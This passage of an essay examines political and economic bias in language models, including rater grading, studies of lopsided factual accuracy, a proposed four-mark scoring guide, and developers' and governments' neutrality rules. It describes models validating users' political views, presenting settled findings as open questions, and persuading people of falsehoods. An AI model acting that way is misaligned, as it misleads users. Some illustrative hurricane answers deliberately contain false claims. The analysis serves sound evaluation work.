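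Four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also reacted most strongly to unemployment when Chupilkin gave them the fiscal stimulus scenario. The size of the reaction ranged from 12 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 42 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced all of these and may respond differently.

The experiment comes closer to measuring welfare weights than a question such as "should the government adopt a stimulus?", because in the experiment a model can't reject the stimulus by claiming that it won't create jobs. Factual beliefs may still affect the answers, for example if the model assumes that unemployment will lead to crime or illness that the forecasts leave out. The results also can't show that the weights are wrong, or that they came from raters. They do show that a model's verdict can depend on its weights, which a user might miss. If a model calls a policy "bad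 economics" because unemployment would rise, a reader who cares more about growth needs to know that the verdict depends on giving priority to avoiding unemployment.

A different task can give nearly the opposite impression. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 models divided work among 12 recipients, some much better at it than others. Giving most of the work to the best recipients produced more for the cost, while spreading it out was more equal. Most models favoured output. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly equal division, the model that divided the work most equally scored 0.64, while handing it out at random scored 0.82.

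The recipients in this simulation were smaller language models answering trivia and mathematics questions, so a model might reasonably have given little weight to equality among them. The allocations also changed when Shi and colleagues added threats or temptations to the instructions.

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models to divide social budgets in Spain and Germany, and concluded that their priorities don't fit on a left–right scale. The models favoured subjects that get a lot of public attention, such as housing and youth unemployment, over pensions and routine health care. The label "left-leaning" therefore does little to predict how a model will weigh priorities on a particular question.

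### When errors pass as opinions

When raters excuse an error, they weaken the training signal that would correct it. Suppose again that 100 raters compare the two housing answers, but this time only 20 know that more building in a region tends to lower rents. Another 30 believe the opposite. The remaining 50 think housing is a political subject on which nobody can be wrong, so they choose by style and split about evenly. The accurate answer gets about 45 votes, 20 from the first group and 25 from the last. The false answer wins by 0.20 points, although only 30 raters believe it.

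If the 50 had checked the claim and accepted the evidence, the accurate answer would have won 70 votes and led by 0.85 points. If all 100 had treated the claim as an opinion, the scores would have been about equal, and further training would have left the model repeating the misconception as often as before. Models learn from text written by the public, so a common public misconception is likely to be common in the model too.

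Excusing errors can also teach a model to present settled findings as open questions. Raters who want to be fair on political subjects may reward phrases such as "experts disagree", whether or not the experts do. The Clark Center panel almost unanimously expected the end of the expanded health insurance subsidies to leave many more Americans uninsured, so an answer that called economists divided on this would sound balanced and be false. (The reluctance of models to choose "strongly agree" in Gürdal and Torul's tests might have a similar origin, but their study doesn't show where it came from.)

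Some training methods reward balance directly. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes one in which researchers generate a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. A second model then places each new answer on a scale from 1 to 5 between these two, and the midpoint, 3, earns the highest reward. A separate helpfulness score discourages the model being trained from refusing to commit.

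The method is about how an answer frames a subject, and a middle position is often sensible when the choice is between values. But suppose one side answers that foreign sellers pay an entire tariff, and the other that buyers at home pay most of it. If prices show that buyers at home paid most of it, an answer halfway between the two is less accurate than the second one. A developer who used this reward without first separating out the factual claims would train the model to move away from the evidence.

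Users may still welcome the change. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) reports a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall in which 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, the answers expressed more ambivalence and people found them more neutral. The study's topics mostly involved trade-offs between values, where ambivalence may be appropriate. The danger is that developers will also use perceived neutrality to judge answers to questions that have a factual answer.

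If raters excuse errors mainly when they like the conclusion, the model could end up making more mistakes in one political direction than in the other, even on purely factual questions.

### More accurate in one direction

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of lopsided accuracy in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*. They used their EconCausal collection, where the correct answer to each item is the effect reported by one published study. Without seeing the study's result, four language models judged what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect it to be. In a typical case, the free-market supporter would expect a minimum wage increase to reduce employment, and the supporter of intervention would not.

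The two expectations differed for 1,056 of the 10,490 items. In 878 of these, the published result matched one of the two sides. Lee and colleagues then asked 20 models to predict the results:

| Models | Correct when the evidence favoured the interventionist expectation | Correct when it favoured the market expectation | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | 8.5 |
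| 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | 14.2 |

(Closed models are available only through their developers' services, while anyone can download the open ones. Rounding explains why the first gap isn't 8.4.)

Of the 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the evidence favoured the interventionist expectation. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were 3.3 and 0.9 points more accurate on the market side, and Gemini 3 Flash, which was almost even. The newer models generally leaned less towards intervention than the older ones. The average gap varied by subject, from 20 points on health care to one point on trade.

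Because the questions are factual, this is better evidence about accuracy than the scores for political statements, but it doesn't show that the models have an ideology. The published results favoured the interventionist expectation in 57.7% of the 878 items, and when the models' predictions matched one side's expectation, they matched the interventionist one 59.5% of the time. A model could produce a gap just from having learned which way results usually go.

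Suppose a model has learned the answers to 40% of the items and guesses on the rest, choosing the interventionist side 57.7% of the time. It would be right on 74.6% of the items where the evidence favours intervention and 65.4% of those where it favours markets, a gap of 9.2 points. That is close to the average gap for the closed models, even though this hypothetical model has no political preference.

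The direction of the mistakes helps separate the two explanations. The imaginary model would make about 128 mistakes in each direction, because it guesses the interventionist side more often but has fewer chances to be wrong when it does. Mistakes towards intervention exceeded those towards markets by an average of 2.3% of all mistakes among the closed models and 7.3% among the open ones. So the uneven mix of results could account for most of the closed models' gap, while the open models seem to lean further towards intervention than the evidence does.

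Lee and colleagues checked whether the market items were harder. They matched 352 items on each side by subject and difficulty, as judged by a model, and the average gap across all 20 models fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. This makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out guessing. A model that has learned which way published results usually go will guess the same way on a balanced set of questions.

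The labels are another weak point, since language models decided what each side would expect. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the labels and accepted 94% and 98% of them. However, they saw each label before judging it, and people tend to accept reasonable suggestions they might not have made themselves. GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok models supplied the labels, and models from those families were also among those tested. A shared stereotype about what free-market economists believe could therefore have affected both the labels and the predictions.

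The gap is a problem for users whatever its cause. Most of these models are more likely to give a wrong answer about a policy when the evidence favours the market view, and the user will probably take that answer for a summary of research. Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this, so a developer has to measure accuracy separately according to which view the evidence favours.

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Fulay and colleagues trace their results to raters' grades. Fulay and colleagues' 12 combinations used only true and false statements, with no human preferences. Lee and colleagues compared two Qwen models before and after training to follow instructions, and the gap grew from 11.5 to 16.4 points in one and from 9.9 to 20.3 in the other. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found a similar pattern in policy recommendations for the United States, as rated by GPT-4o mini. Recommendations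 from models that had only been through pretraining were rated as leaning left, and those from chatbots usually as leaning further left.

Confused grades may have contributed to the increase, but instruction training also uses example answers and other material, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Raters probably didn't cause the ten or so points that existed before instruction training began.

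## Grading instructions that keep facts and values apart

Grading can't undo everything a model learned in pretraining, but developers can avoid adding to the confusion between facts and values by asking raters to give each answer more than one score.

### Four marks for each answer

The scoring guide in this table gives an answer four marks, each from 0 to 2. Nobody has tested this guide, so it is only an illustration.

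| Mark | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of factual claims | A claim that the verdict relies on contradicts the answer key | The main claims fit the key, but a smaller one doesn't | Every claim fits the key |
| Statement of uncertainty | Certain where the evidence is weak, or doubtful where it is strong | Only a general hedge, such as "estimates vary" | Makes clear which claims are uncertain and what they depend on |
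| Disclosure of value premises | Presents a verdict as though the facts settled it | Relies on a word such as "fair" without giving its standard | Names the value judgment behind the verdict, or leaves the verdict open |
| Fair treatment of rival values | Ignores or insults people with other priorities | Treats some priorities fairly but leaves out an important one | Describes each main priority in terms its supporters would accept |

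For the first mark, the rater works from a list of the answer's claims, including any unstated ones the argument needs. It helps if a colleague draws up the list and leaves out the recommendation, so that the rater can't mark down the facts out of dislike for it. If the key doesn't cover a claim, the rater writes "not checked" instead of guessing.

The last mark is difficult for one person to give, since few people can judge whether an opposing view has been presented fairly. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes calling an answer on a controversial topic neutral if as many people as possible on each side say that it fairly includes their perspective, and if the same percentage of each side approves. A team could ask a few supporters and a few opponents of a policy and compare their approval rates.

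Stray doesn't think accuracy is enough for neutrality, because you can deceive people using only true facts. But a false answer can also win approval from both sides. Suppose 80% of each side approve of an answer that says experts are evenly split on whether building more homes lowers rents, while 60% of each side approve of a correct answer. Under Stray's rule, graders would choose the false answer, so the rule suits the fourth mark but can't replace the first.

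### Three answers to the hurricane question

The original answer was "banning price rises after a hurricane keeps shops stocked and is fair to poor families, so the state should do it". Suppose a second model is just as confident in the other direction:

> Economics proves that the ban is wrong. Higher prices make people buy less and bring in more deliveries, and only people who don't understand markets want a ban.

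A third model describes the likely effects and then the choice that remains:

> A ban keeps water cheap for the first customers, but the shelves will probably empty sooner. It's uncertain whether poor families would get more water, because that depends on who reaches the shop first, how many people can afford the higher price and whether the shop limits each customer. The emptier shelves are a reason to let prices rise if you care most about keeping goods available, but you may want a ban anyway if you think nobody should profit from an emergency.

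The team needs an answer key to mark these. Suppose the team has reviewed studies of past storms and found that bans usually empty the shelves sooner, that higher prices bring in some extra deliveries, and that the effect on poor families varies from place to place.

The original answer gets 0 for accuracy because its verdict relies on the claim about stocks. It also gets 0 for uncertainty and for rival values, but 1 for disclosure, since "fair" at least signals a value judgment.

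The second answer is right about buying and deliveries. But its remark about people who don't understand markets is also a factual claim, and it is false, since Angus Deaton supported Connecticut's bill against price gouging. The answer therefore scores 1 for accuracy. It also loses its marks for disclosure because "Economics proves that the ban is wrong" presents a value judgment as a finding. The rater shouldn't deduct accuracy marks for that same fault.

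The third answer loses one mark because it leaves out the view that shopkeepers have a right to set their own prices.

To compare these marks with a single overall score, suppose 100 raters each score the answers from 1 to 7. Each rater gives 6 to the answer that agrees with their view, 2 to the one that opposes it, and 4 to the one that leaves the choice open.

| Answer | Accuracy | Uncertainty | Value premises | Rival values | Overall score if 60 raters support the ban | Overall score if 40 do |
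|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| "Economics proves" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Open choice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With the overall score, the winning answer depends on which raters the company hired, and the open answer comes second either way. Real raters are less partisan than these and give some credit for accuracy, but the more they reward agreement, the closer their scores come to this result.

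### An error presented even-handedly

Adding up the four marks would bring back some of the problem. The original answer and the "economics proves" answer both total 1, although one is wrong about the shelves and the other is mostly right about them. The total is even more misleading for an answer like this:

> A ban will probably keep shops better stocked, though estimates vary. Supporters also think it is wrong to profit from an emergency, while opponents believe shopkeepers have a right to set their own prices. The choice depends on which principle matters more to you.

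This answer is polite and treats both principles fairly, but it repeats the original answer's mistake about the shelves. A reader who wants poor families to find water in the shops may therefore choose the ban because of that mistake. Under the guide, the answer scores 0 for accuracy, 1 for uncertainty and 2 for each of the other two criteria, a total of 5.

A team can prevent this by never letting an answer that scores 0 for accuracy win a comparison. The "economics proves" answer would then beat the polite one, but neither is a good example for a model to copy, so the team could leave both out of the training data. Keeping the marks separate in the reward model also helps, because a combined score lets a strength on one standard hide a failure on the other.

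The polite answer is also a useful test of the rules developers and governments have written, because most of those rules are about balance.

### OpenAI's rules and its bias test

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. This value covers both settled and contested facts, and it resembles the first two marks in the guide.

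The model should approach questions about values objectively by default. Users can ask it to argue from a particular perspective, but it shouldn't adopt one because it thinks they would like to hear it. If someone has praised trade unions in earlier chats and then asks what a $15 minimum wage would do to jobs, the model should give the same estimate it would give anyone else. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* similarly promises that settings for tone and style will change how the model communicates the facts but not the facts themselves.

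An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) also told the model to apply the same reasoning and standards to similar cases. In one example, two students, Maria and Mike, submit the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem, and the model should give them the same score. The rule is sensible, but a model could follow it and still give both students full marks for a faulty proof.

The polite answer's mistake about the shelves is a failure of accuracy under the current Spec, but the Spec describes intended behaviour and doesn't test it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one, but says many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach the model what to do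 in difficult cases. A scoring guide whose only example of a factual error is "the Earth is flat" would have the same weakness.

OpenAI does have a test for political bias, described in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). According to *OpenAI Reports 30% Reduction in Political Bias with GPT-5*, each prompt comes with a reference response that shows what neutrality should look like, and 12.9% of the test concerns the economy and work. The grading covers five kinds of bias:

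- dismissing or belittling the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several perspectives are warranted
- refusing to engage with political questions

Factual accuracy isn't one of the five. The polite answer doesn't belittle anyone, covers both sides and leaves out the model's opinion, so it would probably do well. The reference response might contain the right fact about shelves, but a grader who noticed the difference would have no obvious place to record it. The 30% reduction therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 knew more economics than earlier models.

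Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argued that OpenAI's method, read closely, shows something different from the objectivity the company talks about. That seems fair, because the test mostly measures how a model behaves towards a user. This is worth measuring, but it leaves open whether the user gets the right facts. MediaPost reports that when bias appeared, it was usually personal opinion, one-sided coverage or emotional escalation, while refusals and belittling were rare.

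### Anthropic's test and the American order

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models separates facts from values more explicitly. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to hold back its opinion mainly where informed people disagree because of different values or ambiguous evidence. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. Under this rule, the open answer is right to leave the choice to the user, and the polite answer should have stated the facts about the shelves correctly.

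An earlier character trait, which Anthropic quotes in its account of political even-handedness, is harder to apply. It describes presenting "objective data" without suggesting that people need to change their mindset, and informing them rather than challenging their existing beliefs. But the objective data contradict the belief of someone who is sure that new housing raises rents, and a rater with only this trait to go on might penalise an answer that corrects that person. Anthropic calls its work on such traits experimental and says it revises them regularly.

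Anthropic's Paired Prompts test sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political viewpoints, such as an essay for the hurricane ban and another against it, and compares the replies. The grader checks whether both essays are equally thorough, whether they acknowledge opposing arguments and whether the model refuses either request. This would expose a model that writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a short, reluctant one for the other. But it would miss a factual error that both essays share. For example, both could wrongly assume that a ban keeps shops well stocked, while one praises the ban and the other defends shopkeepers' rights.

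President Trump's order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets two principles for the models the American government buys. Under the first, models must be truthful when someone asks for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The exception for judgments that users can see is close to the guide's mark for disclosing value premises.

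As written, the order covers the polite answer's mistake, but whether anyone would catch it depends on how the government checks. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites a Reuters report from December 2025, when the guidance for the order came out, that companies selling AI to the government would have to measure political bias. A company could meet that requirement with a test like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, neither of which checks economic facts. The order also doesn't settle who decides which facts are true, a sensitive question when the government buying the AI has its own economic policies.

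### Corrections from a model that seems neutral

Developers have a practical reason to care about neutrality even on factual questions, because people may not accept a correction from a source they think is against them. In *LLMs can Correct Economic Falsehoods When Perceived as Neutral*, DiGiuseppe described a study in two waves. The first wave recorded participants' economic misconceptions. In the second, participants discussed those misconceptions with a model, some after reading claims that it was biased. In a pilot with 500 Americans, the model changed people's minds, though less often when they had been led to think it favoured the other party.

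The larger experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison used a single survey in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 2,414 people they first recruited, 93% held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The final sample was 2,144 people. Each had a short conversation with GPT-4.1 about one such belief, with three messages from each side. Before it began, a random quarter of the sample saw only a waiting screen and the others read one of three warnings:

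| Shown before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 |
| Training data favour the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive and a photo of him with a politician from the other party | 0.86 |

The strongest warning reduced the correction by 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%) and lowered the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. The remaining group read that AI systems can be biased, but not in which direction, and changed their minds about as much as people who had no warning. So people seem to discount a model they think is on the other side, rather than one that is merely imperfect. Those who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more, so they don't seem to have stopped listening.

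The warnings may have reduced the model's effect by more than 28%. Everyone in the sample agreed with a misconception at the start, and some people who give an extreme answer will give a milder one later regardless of what happens in between. No group was asked twice without a relevant conversation, so the size of this drift is unknown. If it accounted for 0.20 points in every group, the model's real effect was 1.00 point without a warning and 0.66 with the strongest one, a reduction of 34%.

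Some of the misconceptions also mix facts with values. One was that the federal government "should" balance its budget in hard times, as a household must, and another began "Trade deficits are bad". A person can accept everything economists say about government borrowing and still want a balanced budget because she thinks it's wrong to leave debts to her grandchildren. If the model talked her out of that, it changed a value judgment as well as correcting any factual error.

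The experiment concerned people's beliefs about the model, which was itself hardly neutral. The researchers had told it to choose whatever arguments, tone and style would best persuade the person of the economists' view, without making up evidence. So the results don't show that an answer with better marks for disclosure or fairness would persuade more people. They suggest that a model known for slipping value judgments into its economic answers would be less able to correct people from the other party. The study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also found that more users trusted models told to be neutral, as Harrison (2025) reports.

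Trust in an answer is only useful if its facts are right. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which models were good at promoting falsehoods as well as truths. If a neutral manner makes true claims more persuasive, it probably does the same for false ones, so the polite answer about the hurricane could mislead more people than the insulting one.

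### Time and agreement

Giving an answer four separate marks takes longer than giving it one overall score. Suppose three raters each grade the same 1,000 answers. If an overall score takes three minutes, the grading takes 150 hours in total. If the four marks take ten minutes, six for the facts and uncertainty and four for the values, it takes 500 hours.

The marks can be divided among raters, though. One specialist could give the first two marks for all 1,000 answers in 100 hours, and three raters could give the other two in 200 hours. That would still cost twice as much as the overall score. A company could save more by using a model for the first pass and using the guide only for policy questions, since most of what people ask a chatbot doesn't need it.

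Separate marks can also make agreement look worse. If two raters agree on each of four marks 85% of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated, they agree on all four only 52% of the time. A manager may be used to seeing 73% for overall rankings, but the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the guide has failed, because separate marks also show where the raters differ. If they mostly agree on accuracy and split on rival values, the team can use the factual marks and knows what to discuss.

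Agreement on each mark also depends on how well the team has written the guide. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed criteria produced far more agreement than a short definition. The guide's 12 short descriptions are closer to the short definition, so they would need worked cases. Mowshowitz's complaint is a reason to choose hard ones. The generator that cost $850 after the storm would be a good choice, because its price is excessive by one standard and not by another.

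### Who decides what counts as accurate

Grading facts separately from values gives a lot of power to whoever writes the answer key. DiGiuseppe and Robison let ChatGPT work out the economists' consensus on each topic on its own. That may be fine for an experiment on persuasion, but a company that did the same in training would be grading one model's factual claims against another model's answers, and any bias towards one side in those answers would be built into the grades.

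A human who writes the answer key can also bias it. She can make either side of the minimum-wage dispute look ignorant by choosing only the studies that find positive employment effects, or only those that find large job losses. A team can limit this by recording the source and date of every entry and giving a range where studies disagree. It can let raters challenge entries with evidence and have economists who disagree about policy review the key together. It could count how often the key contradicts claims popular on the left and on the right, although unequal counts wouldn't prove bias, since one side may make more mistakes on the topics chosen.

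Choosing the evidence still requires judgment, but so does giving an overall score. A rater who gives one checks the answer against whatever he happens to believe about shops, jobs or rents, and nobody can inspect or correct those beliefs.

### When the user wants a recommendation

Someone who asks "should the state ban price rises?" may be irritated to get a list of considerations instead of advice. If the guide always rewarded answers that leave the choice open, models would learn to avoid taking a position, even when a user asks for one.

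Under the guide, a recommendation can get full marks if the value judgment behind it is visible. Often the user supplies that judgment. If she writes that she cares most about poor families getting water, the model can recommend a ban on price increases combined with a limit of one case per customer without choosing her values for her. It can also explain why the limit matters and mention that free water from the state might work better than either. If it recommended letting prices rise instead, she could ask it to show that poor families would get more water that way, which is a factual question.

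OpenAI's 2025 Spec took a similar approach to investment advice. When a user asks whether to buy a certain company's stock, OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model only replies that it can't advise and that the choice depends on the user's goals and risk tolerance. In the approved reply, the model still declines to answer directly, but it adds that most people do better with broad index funds and offers to set out the case for and against the stock. Answering a question about price controls with only "It depends on your values" is just as unhelpful.

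The case is harder when the user wants a verdict but gives no hint of her priorities. The model could ask about them or give one recommendation for each of the main ones. If it picks a priority and says so, the answer can still score well on disclosure, but the same choice may reach millions of people who asked the same question. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Stating the priority removes the secrecy, but most people won't argue with a default, so the developer still has to decide which priority, if any, its model should assume.
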